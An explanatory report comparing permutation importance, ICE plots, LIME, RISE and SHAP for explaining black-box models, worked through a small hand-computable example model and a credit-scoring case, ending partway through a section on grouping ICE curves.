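# Permutation importance, ICE plots, LIME, RISE and SHAP compared as complementary explanation methods

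## The five questions and the example model

Permutation importance, ICE plots, LIME, RISE and SHAP are five methods from the field of explainable AI for explaining what a trained machine-learning model does. They all change the model's input, run the model again, and measure how the output changes, so none of them needs access to the model's internals. They differ in what they change, what they measure, and how they summarize the measurements for a reader. As a result, they can give different answers about the same model even when each is applied correctly.

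Researchers often treat such methods as complements. *XAI-Arena* (2026), which tests whether language models can judge explanations, covers five "complementary explanation paradigms": SHAP, LIME, permutation importance, partial dependence plots (averaged ICE curves) and DiCE. However, *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which practitioners from industry and science chose explanation methods mostly on superficial grounds, such as the year of publication or whether the output matched what they already believed. It is better to choose a method by the question it answers, and stating those questions requires some terminology.

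### Models, data and error

In this report, a model is a function that takes a list of values and returns a number. The inputs are its *features*, one complete set of input values is an *instance*, and the number it returns is the *prediction*.

In the textbook chapter *Model Interpretation*, Dandl, Biecek and colleagues explain a loan model of this kind. They trained it on a table of German credit records, in which each row is an applicant and each column is a feature. The ten features include the loan's amount and duration and the applicant's age, savings and checking account status. The model predicts the probability that an applicant is a good credit risk. For an applicant they call Charlie, the prediction is 60.1%.

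With an image classifier, the instance is a picture, the features are its pixels or patches of neighbouring pixels, and the prediction is the model's score for a class such as "cow". *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) starts from a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, detected a cow. We would like to know which part of the photograph was responsible. Methods for images return pictures largely because a single pixel, unlike a column in a lender's table, has no name or meaning.

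Both of these are *black-box models* when an analyst studies them only through their inputs and outputs. Sometimes the owner keeps the model's internals secret. More often they are open to inspection, but they consist of hundreds of decision trees or millions of numerical weights, and a person learns very little from reading them. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) call a method *model-agnostic* if it can explain any model because it treats every model as a black box. All five methods can work this way. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the black-box methods for vision models as relying only on forward passes, which are ordinary runs of the model, here on altered inputs. The explanation therefore depends on which altered inputs the analyst decides to try.

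Developers fit a model to *training data*, which are rows with known outcomes. A *loss* function measures how far a prediction is from the true outcome. The loss used below is squared error, the square of the difference, so a prediction of 3 for a true value of 1 has a loss of 4. The model's error on a dataset is its average loss over the rows. Error on the training rows tends to be lower than error on new data, because the model may have fitted patterns peculiar to those rows, so developers hold some rows back as *test data*. Dandl and colleagues therefore advise computing permutation importance, which is based on error, on test data. For ICE curves and Shapley values, which use only predictions, they think the choice of rows matters less.

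An *interaction* means that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. For example, a loan model might penalise a large loan heavily when the applicant has no savings and hardly at all when the applicant has plenty. The loan amount then has no single effect, so any method that gives one number per feature has to include the interaction in that number in some way.

### Global and local explanations

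A *global* explanation covers the model's behavior over a whole dataset, and a *local* explanation covers one prediction. An auditor at the bank probably wants to know which columns matter across all applicants, while Charlie wants to know which ones mattered in Charlie's own case. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) makes much the same distinction for images, calling an explanation local if it applies to one image and global if it explains an entire class.

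Neither kind can replace the other. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that features with global importance may not matter for a given instance, and vice versa. For example, a column for other debtors that is empty for nearly everyone would have little importance in a global explanation, but it could still decide the outcome of the one application where it was filled in.

Permutation importance is global, while LIME, SHAP and RISE are local. Each ICE curve is also local, but analysts usually draw one for every row of a dataset. The average of those curves, called the partial dependence plot (PDP), is global.

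### Three things called "importance"

The word "importance" causes confusion because papers use it for different things. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses it for the values that SHAP assigns to features in one prediction. Petsiuk and colleagues call a RISE heat map an importance map. Dandl and colleagues keep "feature importance" for global scores that rank the features.

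In *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models*, Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl (2018) propose using "importance" only for measures that concern the model's performance, which require the true outcomes. They use "effects", "contributions" or "attributions" for measures that concern only the prediction and don't require outcomes. They acknowledge that other authors use "importance" for both. It helps to split their second group in two, which gives three notions: reliance, effect and attribution.

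*Reliance* is how much worse the model does without the information in a feature. The term comes from *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, where Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) preferred "model reliance" to "importance" to make clear that they meant how much a model depends on a variable for its accuracy. Reliance has a size but no direction, so the bank cannot use it to learn whether larger loans raise or lower the score. It is also specific to one model. Fisher and colleagues stress that a variable one accurate model depends on heavily may be unimportant to another model that predicts about as well.

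*Effect* is how the prediction changes as a feature's value changes. It has a direction and a shape (the prediction may rise, level off and fall again). It doesn't depend on whether the predictions are correct, so a loan model that was wrong about every applicant would still have well-defined effects.

*Attribution* is a feature's share in one prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define it narrowly as splitting a single prediction into per-feature contributions. These contributions are measured against a baseline. Charlie's 60.1% might be compared with the average applicant's prediction or with that of an applicant with some fixed standard profile, and the shares will generally differ. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions of this sort. They also distinguish attribution from causal effect, which concerns what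 would happen if someone intervened to change the feature.

Whether a feature is important to a model can depend on whether we mean the feature's effect, the model's reliance on it, or its attribution. Suppose a loan model subtracts one point from the score for every year of an applicant's age, but age is unrelated to repayment and to every other column. Age then has a strong effect on the score. The model's reliance on age is zero, however, because shuffling the ages among the applicants doesn't change the error on average. For an applicant of exactly average age, the attribution measured against the average prediction is also zero.

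### What each method answers

Permutation feature importance (PFI) measures how much the loan model relies on a feature by how much the model's error rises when an analyst shuffles that feature's values among the applicants. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2014) introduced the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which shows a feature's effect on the prediction for one applicant, such as what the model would predict for Charlie at other loan amounts with everything else about Charlie unchanged.

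LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the black box's predictions around one instance. The slopes of that model answer the question of which features push the prediction up or down near Charlie, and how steeply. For SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the question is how much of the gap between the average prediction and Charlie's is attributed to each feature. RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) is a method for images, and its question is which parts of the photograph go with a high "cow" score when random masks leave them visible.

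| Method | Question | Takes in | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFI | How much does the error rise after shuffling one feature? | The model, a dataset with true outcomes, a loss function | A ranking of the features |
| ICE | How does one instance's prediction change as one feature varies? | The model, an instance, a feature and a range of values for it | A curve for each instance |
| LIME | How does the prediction respond to each feature close to this instance? | The model, an instance, altered samples and a rule for weighting them by closeness | Local slopes |
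| SHAP | How does this prediction's distance from the average divide among the features? | The model, an instance, background data (rows that supply replacement values) | Shares that add up to that distance |
| RISE | Which regions of this image go with a high output when visible? | The model, an image, a set of random masks | A heat map |

LIME and RISE do not fit neatly into the categories of reliance, effect and attribution. LIME's slopes are effects within a small neighbourhood, but Lundberg and Lee class LIME with SHAP as an attribution method. A RISE score is only loosely an attribution, because it is an average output and not a share of anything. Both methods can produce a coloured overlay on an image, but *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* notes that the two overlays cannot be compared directly because there is no common definition of an explanation. However, PFI, LIME, SHAP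 and RISE all fit a formal framework based on removing features, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) developed in *Explaining by Removing*.

All five methods explain the model, which may not match the world. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has learned to detect cows by the grass around them. A correct explanation of that classifier highlights the grass.

### The example model

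Real models make poor teaching examples, because nobody knows independently what the right explanation would be. A function small enough to work out by hand avoids that problem:

f(x) = x1 + 2·x2·x3

The example model f has four features, x1 to x4. Each takes the value −1 or +1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The outcome y equals f(x) exactly, and the loss is squared error.

The contribution of x1 to the sum does not depend on the other features. x2 and x3 affect the prediction only through their product, which is a pure interaction, so raising x2 raises the prediction when x3 is +1 and lowers it when x3 is −1. x4 is a column in the data but does not appear in the formula. It is included to show what each method returns for a feature that the model never uses.

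The instance to explain is (1, 1, 1, 1), with all four features at +1. Its prediction is 1 + 2·1·1 = 3.

For the mean prediction, note that four features with two values each give 16 possible rows, all equally likely. The prediction depends only on x1 and on the product x2·x3, so the 16 rows fall into four equal groups:

| x1 | x2·x3 | Prediction | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 | 4 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
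| −1 | +1 | 1 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | −3 | 4 |

The mean prediction is (3 − 1 + 1 − 3)/4 = 0. The instance's prediction is 3 above the mean, and no row has a higher one.

The model's error is zero on every row because y equals f(x). By comparison, always guessing the mean of 0 would give an average squared error of (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. Because the formula is given and not learned from data, there is no need to distinguish training rows from test rows. The example also has no noise in the outcome and no correlation between the features, while real datasets nearly always have both. This makes it an easy case, and a method that works well on it may still fail on credit data.

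RISE works on images, so here the four features become four regions of a picture. Each region has brightness 1 in the instance, and a mask sets the regions it covers to 0. No row of the table contains a 0, so every image with a covered region is an *off-distribution input*, one unlike anything in the data. The formula still returns a number for such an image. For example, the output is 1 + 2·0·0 = 1 when only the first region is visible.

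## Ranking features by permutation importance

Permutation importance shuffles a feature's column instead of deleting it because a trained model usually can't run with an input missing. After the shuffle, every row still has a value and the column contains the same set of values, but each row's value is no longer related to its outcome.

For one feature, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on a dataset with known outcomes and compute its average loss.
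2. Shuffle the feature's column, leaving the other columns and the outcomes in place.
3. Run the same model on the altered rows, without retraining it, and compute the average loss again.
4. Subtract the first loss from the second.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh shuffles and average the results.

The analyst then restores the column, does the same for every other feature, and ranks the features by score. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, an R package for measuring feature importance, give the quantity that this procedure estimates. In the notation used here it is

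PFI_j = E[L(y, f(x_j′, x_−j))] − E[L(y, f(x))]

E is the average over the data, and L is the loss. The value x_j′ of feature j is drawn independently of the rest of the row, and x_−j is the row's other features, which are unchanged.

### From random forests to any model

Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree trains on a random part of the data, which leaves out some rows. Breiman shuffled a feature's values among the left-out rows, measured how much worse the tree's predictions became, and averaged the result over the trees. Fisher and colleagues mention a related measure from neural network research in the late 1990s that added noise to an input.

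"Model reliance", published by Fisher and colleagues in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2019, shuffles the inputs to the whole model rather than to each tree, so it works for any model. They also replaced the single random shuffle with an average over all pairings, in which each row receives the feature value of every other row in turn, but never its own, which would bias the estimate. For 1,000 rows this takes 999,000 predictions. A version that needs fewer predictions splits the dataset in half and swaps the feature's values between the halves. Most software instead shuffles several times, which Casalicchio and colleagues show approximates the average over every possible shuffle.

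### Scores for the example model

The model f(x) = x1 + 2·x2·x3 has zero error before shuffling, so each feature's score is the error after its column is shuffled. Shuffling a column of −1s and +1s gives half of the rows, on average, the opposite value.

| Shuffled feature | Change in prediction if the value flips | Squared error in that row | PFI (half the rows flip) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
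| x2 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| x3 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| x4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ranking looks sensible, but the sizes of the importances are harder to interpret. Shuffling x2 raises the error to 8, while always predicting the mean, which uses no features, gives an error of only 5. The error after shuffling is higher because the model still uses the shuffled values as if they were correct.

If a developer removed the x2 column and trained a new model, the best available prediction would be x1 alone, with an error of 4. The value of 8 therefore doesn't measure the effect of doing without x2. Burk and colleagues call removing a feature and retraining leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO). Fisher and colleagues regard LOCO as a measure of the training algorithm, since it compares two models and doesn't show how much either relies on the feature.

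### Why the scores don't add up

The four scores sum to 18, but shuffling all the features together raises the error by only 10. Each row then gets the prediction of another random row, and the average squared difference between two random predictions is twice the predictions' variance of 5.

The missing 8 comes from the interaction. Shuffling x2 makes the product x2·x3 useless, which gives x2 an importance of 8. Shuffling x3 does the same damage, so x3 also gets 8. Shuffling both together still gives 8, because there is only one product to lose. Adding the separate scores therefore counts the product twice, and a chart showing x2 with 44% of the total importance (8 out of 18) would mean very little.

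Casalicchio and colleagues found the same thing in a simulation where the outcome was X1 + X2 + X3 + X1·X2 plus noise, with each term equally strong. They trained several kinds of model on 10,000 rows and computed importance on 500 test sets of 100 rows. For the models that could learn the interaction, X1 and X2 each scored about twice as high as X3. Casalicchio and colleagues also propose Shapley feature importance, which splits an interaction equally among the features involved and reduced the ratio to about 1.5. On the example model, it would give 2, 4, 4 and 0, which sum to 10.

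An analyst also can't tell from PFI scores whether features interact at all. The additive model x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 gets the scores 2, 8, 8 and 0 too, if its predictions also match the outcomes exactly. Shuffling all of its features together raises the error by 18, which is the sum of those scores. With independent features and squared error, a gap between the sum of the scores and the increase in error from the joint shuffle is therefore an easily computed sign that features interact.

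Averaging importance over the whole dataset can also hide where a feature matters. In another simulation, Casalicchio and colleagues gave X1 a strong effect when X3 was 0 and a weak one when X3 was 1, and X2 the opposite pattern. X1 and X2 were almost equally important overall, but among the rows with X3 = 0, X1 had an importance of about 152 and X2 about 1.4.

### Test data or training data

Overfitting can give a useless feature a high score on the training data. Suppose the outcome is a coin toss, −1 or +1, and one column holds a different random number for each row. A flexible enough model can memorise which number goes with which outcome, so its training error is zero. After the column is shuffled, the model predicts for each row the outcome it memorised for some other row. Half of these predictions are wrong, each with a squared error of 4, so the column's score is 2. Above, x1 received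 the same score for a real effect.

On new rows, the model's predictions are no better than coin tosses, whether or not the column is shuffled. The error is 2 in both cases, so the PFI is 0. The training score does show that the model relies on the column for its training accuracy, but not that the column helps to predict anything new, which is what most people want to know.

Breiman avoided this problem by using leftover rows. Fisher and colleagues argue that separate test data are not strictly necessary. They prove a bound on the estimation error that holds for every model in a class at once, so an analyst can train a model and measure its reliance on the same rows if the class is not too complex for the sample size. That condition is hard to check for a large neural network or a big set of boosted trees, so held-out rows seem the better default. Computing importance on both the training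 and held-out rows takes little computation, and if a feature scores high only on the training rows, the model has probably overfitted to it.

### The loss, and difference or ratio

The scores are in the units of the loss, so changing the loss changes them. With absolute error instead of squared error, the example model's scores become 1, 2, 2 and 0. The order is the same, but x2 is now twice as important as x1 instead of four times. Classification error can change the scores more, because it counts only predictions that cross the decision threshold. A feature that moves applicants' predicted chance of being a good risk from 90% to 60% would score zero if the threshold were 50%. The natural choice is the loss the bank would use to judge the model.

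Fisher and colleagues divide the error after permutation by the original error, instead of subtracting as in the formula above. A ratio of 1 means that the model doesn't rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means that permuting the feature doubles the error. Casalicchio and colleagues note that ratios may be easier to compare between models, but become unstable when the original error is close to zero. The ratio is undefined for the example model because its original error is exactly zero.

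The software that Dandl and colleagues use reports importance as a ratio of errors by default. In their credit model, checking account status ranks first, and shuffling it multiplies the classification error by about 1.18. That could be a rise from 20% to 23.6% or from 2% to 2.4%, so the ratio is much more informative when the original error is reported with it.

### Number of repeats

The score from a single shuffle can be far off when there are few rows. On the example's 16 rows, one shuffle of x2 gives the correct score of 8 only about 38% of the time. About a quarter of shuffles give 6 and another quarter give 10. Averaging over ten shuffles cuts the typical error from about 2 to about 0.65.

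Dandl and colleagues' software shuffles each feature five times by default. They recommend more shuffles for useful error bars, and use 100 themselves. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025), a study of the stability of global explanations, used ten shuffles for most of its models.

For the same computing time, using more rows may be better than repeating the shuffles. *FORTE* (2026), a framework for deciding which features to retire from industrial recommender systems, compared these options on 381 groups of features, with ten shuffles each on 15,000 and 150,000 rows. For roughly equal numbers of predictions, using more rows and fewer repeats gave rankings that agreed better with a reference computed on 1.5 million rows. This makes sense because repeats reuse the same rows and can't correct for an unrepresentative sample. The result applies to rankings, not the accuracy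 of individual scores, and the reference used only one shuffle. The paper still finds three to five repeats useful when no more representative rows are available.

### Single features or groups

An analyst can also shuffle several columns at once, moving each row's values in those columns together as a block. This is the natural choice when the columns encode one fact, such as a separate yes/no column for each purpose of a loan. It also measures how much the loan model relies on a kind of information, such as all the columns about an applicant's bank accounts.

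Putting interacting features in the same group avoids the double counting. In the example, x2 and x3 together score 8 and x1 scores 2, which add up to the 10 for all features. However, a group's score doesn't show which of its members matters. Grouping also helps with correlated features, for which *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) warns that shuffling single columns can be highly misleading.

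### Negative scores

A negative score means that the model predicted better after the shuffle, usually by chance. A trained model tends to make slight use of even a worthless column, and on a finite test set the scores for such columns scatter on both sides of zero, so a small negative score means the same as a small positive one.

A large negative score that persists across shuffles and test sets suggests that the model uses the feature in the wrong direction. Suppose a model trained on the example data computes a·x1 + 2·x2·x3, where the correct value of a is 1. The error is (1 − a)² before shuffling x1 and 1 + a² afterwards, so the score is 2a. If the model has the sign backwards, with a = −1, shuffling reduces the error from 4 to 2 and the score is −2. Fisher and colleagues describe this case, which is a ratio below 1 on their scale, and point out that a better model that ignores the feature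 often exists. Here, setting a to 0 reduces the error from 4 to 1.

A useful feature can still have negative scores on individual rows. Casalicchio and colleagues trained a random forest on Boston house prices and split the score of its most important feature by row. The contribution was negative for 18 of the 166 test rows, and removing those rows raised the feature's score from 32.0 to 35.3. Such rows are worth inspecting, but leaving them out of the reported score would overstate the feature's importance.

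### Putting an interval on a score

The right interval depends on what the score is meant to describe. Burk and colleagues distinguish a feature's importance to one fitted model, to a learning algorithm, and in the process that generated the data.

For one fitted model, the analyst can estimate the uncertainty in a feature's importance from the rise in loss in each test row. When x2 is shuffled in the example, the loss rises by 16 in half of the rows and by 0 in the other half, so the standard deviation is 8. With 400 test rows, the standard error is 8/√400 = 0.4, which gives a 95% interval of very roughly 7.2 to 8.8. The error bars in Dandl and colleagues' plot show the 5% and 95% quantiles over repeated shuffles of the same rows, so they leave out the uncertainty from sampling those rows.

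To rank features for a learning algorithm, the analyst has to retrain the model on many random splits of the data and compute the importance scores each time. The splits share training rows, so the scores are not independent and the ordinary confidence interval is much too narrow. Nadeau and Bengio (2003) proposed replacing the ordinary variance of the mean score, s²/m, with s²·(1/m + n_test/n_train), where m is the number of splits, s² is the variance of the scores between splits, and n_test and n_train are the numbers of test and training rows in each split. With 15 splits that each hold out a third of the rows, the corrected interval is nearly three times as wide.

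Burk and colleagues report that *Relating PDP and PFI to the Data Generating Process* (Molnar, Freiesleben and König, 2023) evaluates this correction for PFI and recommends it with 10 to 15 resampled datasets. They also cite 2025 work that recommends 25 splits with 90% of the rows for training. According to Burk and colleagues, the correction improves the intervals' coverage, but the intervals still contain the true value less often than they should.

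Their own demonstration shows how easy it is to misread such an interval. The outcome is 2·x1 + x3 plus a little noise, and x2 is correlated with x1 but has no effect on the outcome. They trained boosted trees on ten splits and measured importance as the drop in R², the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains. The score of x2 was 0.0011, with a corrected interval from 0.0005 to 0.0017. The interval excludes zero, which is probably correct for boosted trees because they pick up a trace of x1 through x2, but it doesn't show that x2 affects the outcome. The score is about 1,500 times smaller than that of x1, so statistical significance is a poor guide to whether the feature matters in practice.

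Testing many features produces more false positives. Among 20 useless features, about one will pass a test at the 5% level by chance. Burk and colleagues recommend controlling the expected share of false positives among the features that pass in exploratory work, and using a stricter correction such as Bonferroni-Holm when the priority is to avoid any false positive.

Showing that a feature has no importance is harder still. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) studies a variant of PFI that draws replacement values consistent with the other features. The variant's standard intervals are valid only if the true importance is not zero, so they can't be relied on to identify useless features. One remedy the paper describes is to widen the interval by c/√n, where n is the number of rows and c is a constant the analyst picks. The wider interval is valid, but its width depends partly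 on the arbitrary choice of c.

Claims about the data-generating process need the most assumptions. They require the model to be unbiased, which Molnar (2022) calls a strong assumption in his thesis, *Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning*. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) shows that a good fit may not be enough, because the error in a model's PFI grows in proportion to the model's deviation from the best possible predictor. By the formula 2a above, a model with a = 0.9 gives x1 a score of 1.8, while the correct model gives it 2, even though the first model's prediction error is only 0.01. The paper's result also assumes that shuffled rows are combinations the data could contain, which holds in the example but often fails when features are correlated.

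Fisher and colleagues instead examine how much any good model might rely on a feature. They consider all the models of a given class whose error is within a small margin of a reference model's, and report the lowest and highest reliance among them. If even the highest reliance is low, a developer can drop the feature with little loss of accuracy. Every accurate model in the class relies heavily on a feature whose lowest reliance is high. They applied this method to COMPAS, a proprietary score for predicting reoffending whose formula they could not see, using criminal records from Broward County, Florida. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one of their well-performing models relied on these features as much as COMPAS does.

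## Drawing ICE curves for individual instances

Permutation importance gives x2 in the example model a score of 8, but the score doesn't show whether a higher x2 raises or lowers the prediction. An ICE curve does, for one instance at a time. To see how the loan amount affects the prediction for Charlie, the applicant from the credit data, an analyst would:

1. Choose a grid of loan amounts.
2. Copy Charlie's row once for each amount on the grid, changing only the loan amount.
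3. Run the model on the copies and plot the predictions against the amounts.

Doing the same for other applicants gives an ICE plot, with one curve for each of them. Some authors call a single curve a "ceteris paribus" curve and an ICE plot a collection of these, as *midr* (2025) does. For feature j and instance i, the curve is

ICE_i(v) = f(v, x_i,−j)

Here v is the grid value and x_i,−j is the instance's own values for all the other features. The PDP, which Friedman introduced in 2001, averages the n curves at each grid value:

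PDP(v) = (1/n) · Σ_i ICE_i(v)

For 1,000 applicants and 20 loan amounts, this takes 20,000 predictions. The PDP needs no further ones.

### Curves for the example model

Each feature in the example model takes only two values, so each curve is a straight line between two points. For the instance (1, 1, 1, 1), raising x1 from −1 to +1 raises the prediction from 1 to 3. The curve for x1 also rises by 2 in every other row, because x1 is added to the rest of the formula. The PDP of x1 therefore rises by 2 as well, from −1 to 1, and represents every row well.

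The curves for x2 depend on x3:

| x1 | x3 | Prediction at x2 = −1 | Prediction at x2 = +1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 3 | +4 |
| +1 | −1 | 3 | −1 | −4 |
| −1 | +1 | −3 | 1 | +4 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −3 | −4 |
| Average (PDP) | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The PDPs of x2 and x4 are both flat at 0. An analyst who looked only at the PDPs could not tell a feature that changes every prediction by 4 from one that the model never uses.

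Goldstein and colleagues showed the same effect with a trained model. They simulated 1,000 rows in which the outcome rose with X2 when X3 was at least 0 and fell just as steeply otherwise. They then fitted boosted trees to the data. In the PDP, X2 appeared to have no meaningful association with the prediction, while the ICE plot showed one group of rising lines and another of falling lines.

A curve for one feature still doesn't show the effect of changing several features together. For the instance (1, 1, 1, 1), changing either x2 or x3 alone to −1 lowers the prediction from 3 to −1, but changing both leaves it at 3.

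### Centred and derivative curves

In a real ICE plot, the curves start at different heights, which can make it hard to see whether their shapes differ. Goldstein and colleagues' centred version, c-ICE, subtracts from each curve its value at a chosen reference point, so all the curves equal 0 there. If the reference point is x2 = −1, the four lines in the table become two, one from 0 to 4 and one from 0 to −4.

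Goldstein and colleagues found that anchoring the curves at the minimum or maximum observed value gave the most readable plots. The height at the far end is then the cumulative effect of moving across the whole range. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) instead anchors the curves at the centre or mean of the inputs. This may be safer when few rows lie near the minimum, because anchoring there would set the baseline for most curves at a value unusual for them. Either way, centring removes the level of the prediction, so Charlie's 60.1% would no longer appear in the plot.

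The derivative version, d-ICE, plots the slope of each curve. If the feature doesn't interact with any other, all the slope curves coincide. Otherwise they spread out, and a second panel shows their standard deviation at each value of the feature. In a random forest for Boston house prices, Goldstein and colleagues found that the average age of an area's homes had almost no effect on the predicted price below about 60. Above 60, the slope was positive for some areas and negative for others. Their software smooths the curves before computing slopes, which matters for tree models because their predictions change in steps.

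### Choosing the grid, the instances and the colours

Goldstein and colleagues used every observed value of the feature as the grid, which takes a million predictions for 1,000 rows. Most analysts use fewer points, spaced equally, placed at quantiles of the feature or drawn at random from its observed values. In *REPID*, Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022) warn that an equally spaced grid can be a problem for highly skewed features. If most loans are small and a few are very large, most of the grid will cover loan sizes that almost nobody takes out. Herbinger and colleagues suggest using a quantile grid or a random sample of values, or transforming the feature. Grid values should also be possible in the data, which rules out 0 for x2 in the example.

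An ICE plot with too many instances becomes unreadable, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) advises against using one in that case. It is usually enough to draw a random sample of the curves and compute the PDP from the full set. Goldstein and colleagues drew only some of the curves for their 5,000 white wines. But a small sample can miss a rare group. If 1% of applicants respond differently from the rest, a random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing none of them.

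Another way to avoid what *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) calls the "spaghetti plot" problem is to replace the curves with a summary, such as quantiles at each grid value. The paper points out that any such summary needs its own justification, and the example model shows why. The four predictions in the table are −3, −1, 1 and 3 at both values of x2, so the quantiles are the same at both ends, and a band between them would be as flat as the PDP. A band around the centred curves would show the divergence.

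Colouring the curves by a second feature can show what an interaction depends on. In the example, colouring the x2 curves by x3 separates the rising lines from the falling ones, while colouring them by x1 leaves both kinds in each colour. Goldstein and colleagues coloured the house-price curves by whether an area's homes had more rooms than the median. The predicted price tended to rise with the homes' age in areas with larger homes and to fall in areas with smaller ones. But the analyst has to guess which feature to colour by, and with ten features each plot has nine candidates.

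### Testing whether an interaction is in the data

Curves that are not parallel prove that the model contains an interaction, apart from differences too small to matter. They don't prove that the process behind the data contains one, because a flexible model can also fit interactions to noise. Goldstein and colleagues propose a visual test for this:

1. Fit a model to the data in which the feature's effect is simply added to the effect of everything else.
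2. Create artificial outcomes by adding randomly reassigned errors to this model's predictions.
3. Train the original type of model on the artificial outcomes and draw its ICE plot. Any lack of parallelism in this plot must come from something other than a real interaction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to get 19 plots, and hide the real plot among them.

If a viewer who has not seen the real plot before can pick it out, the evidence against an additive effect is significant at the 5% level, since a random guess would be right one time in 20.

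They applied the test to data from a clinical trial in which 156 patients received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. They could clearly identify the real plot of the treatment's effect. For the effect of pH on the predicted quality of white wine, the real plot was easy to confuse with one of the others, so they found only modest evidence of an interaction.

### From curves to permutation importance

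Shuffling x2 moves each row to a random point on its own ICE curve. For the instance (1, 1, 1, 1), whose outcome is 3, half of the shuffles leave the prediction at 3 and half move it to −1, the other end of the curve, where the squared error is 16. The average squared error is 8. Every other row gives the same average, so the PFI of x2 is 8.

This shortcut works because the example model's predictions equal the outcomes. In general the curves alone are not enough, because PFI also depends on how far each prediction is from the truth. Casalicchio and colleagues therefore plot the change in loss instead of the prediction:

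ICI_i(v) = L(y_i, f(v, x_i,−j)) − L(y_i, f(x_i))

They call this the individual conditional importance (ICI) curve. Averaging it over all observed values of the feature gives the feature's importance for that row, and averaging those importances over the rows gives the PFI. Averaging the ICI curves across rows at each feature value instead gives a partial importance (PI) curve, whose average is also the PFI. ICE and ICI curves use the same altered rows, so an analyst can get both from one set of predictions. Averages over feature values must follow the feature's distribution, however, because a plain average over an equally spaced grid would give a different number if the feature is skewed.

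The PI curve of x2 is flat at 8, while its PDP is flat at 0. The PDP averages predictions, so rises and falls cancel. The PI curve averages losses, and a squared error counts the same in either direction. Measuring importance by how much a PDP varies would give x2 an importance of zero, which is a good reason not to use that approach. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (Bladen, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the existing global measures.

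PI curves are easy to misread because the horizontal axis shows the value put into the row, not the row's own value. In the Boston data, Casalicchio and colleagues found that LSTAT, a measure of residents' social status, had higher partial importance below 10. Yet when they kept only the areas with an LSTAT below 10, its PFI fell from 32.0 to 10.4. A likely explanation is that much of the added error below 10 came from giving low values to the areas they removed, whose true values were high.

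Bladen and colleagues compute a similar score for each row, using a grid of quantiles and models not trained on that row. They tested it on data where the outcome is 1 only if two features both exceed −1/3. In rows where the second feature is below that threshold, the first can't affect the outcome, and their score for it was practically zero. They report that ICI showed no such difference between these rows and the others. But they describe ICI as shuffling every feature except the one of interest, whereas Casalicchio and colleagues' formula replaces only that feature. Under that formula, a feature that can't change a row's prediction has an importance of exactly zero for that row, so the comparison is probably weak evidence about ICI as originally defined.

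### Grid values without data

Each curve passes through one observed point, and every other point is a prediction for an altered row. Some of those rows may be off-distribution, especially when features are correlated. Goldstein and colleagues recommend marking the observed point on each curve with a dot, so that stretches of the plot without dots stand out.

Goldstein and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which X1 and X2 were never both positive. The random forest's curves for rows with positive X2 still rose as X1 increased above 0, because the model had carried over a pattern from the other rows. No dots appeared on that stretch. In the wine data, the predicted quality of many low-alcohol wines fell as pH increased and then began to rise. The rising part contained no observed wines, and the researchers think the model probably carried it over from the high-alcohol wines.

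Dots help less when the unusual combination involves a feature that the plot doesn't show. An ICE plot for loan amount may have dots across the full range, even though applicants with a particular purpose and duration only have loans within a narrow range of amounts. Colouring the curves by another feature, as in the simulation, shows these gaps one feature at a time.

### Reading a curve as a causal effect

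Charlie's curve shows how the model's output changes when only the loan amount is edited, so it doesn't forecast what would happen if Charlie borrowed less. A smaller loan would probably also have a shorter term, which the copied rows hold fixed. The model may also be using the loan amount as a sign of something else, such as how stretched the applicant's finances are, and lending Charlie less would not change that.

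The causal reading is easier to defend for the depression trial. Goldstein and colleagues treat switching a patient's treatment in the data as a counterfactual that shows how the same patient might have responded to the other treatment. The PDP was flat, but the switch changed individual patients' predicted depression scores by up to 3 points in either direction, which they consider highly clinically significant. Married patients were generally predicted to do better with cognitive therapy, and unmarried patients with paroxetine.

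When a trial assigns treatments at random, a patient's treatment doesn't depend on their other characteristics. Each curve is still only as reliable as the model, which here was trained on data from 156 patients, with 37 other variables. The trial did not randomly assign marital status, so the plot is not evidence that getting married would change how a patient responds.

### Grouping curves to find interactions

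Several methods now search for the feature behind an interaction, so the analyst doesn't have to guess which feature to colour the curves by. *VINE* (2019) clusters ICE curves with similar slopes, then looks for a simple rule that describes each cluster, such as "X3 is above 0". Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio criticise this order because the analyst has to choose the number of clusters and the rules found afterwards can overlap. In their test, two clusters separated the curves sensibly, but starting from five left some groups with both rising and falling curves.

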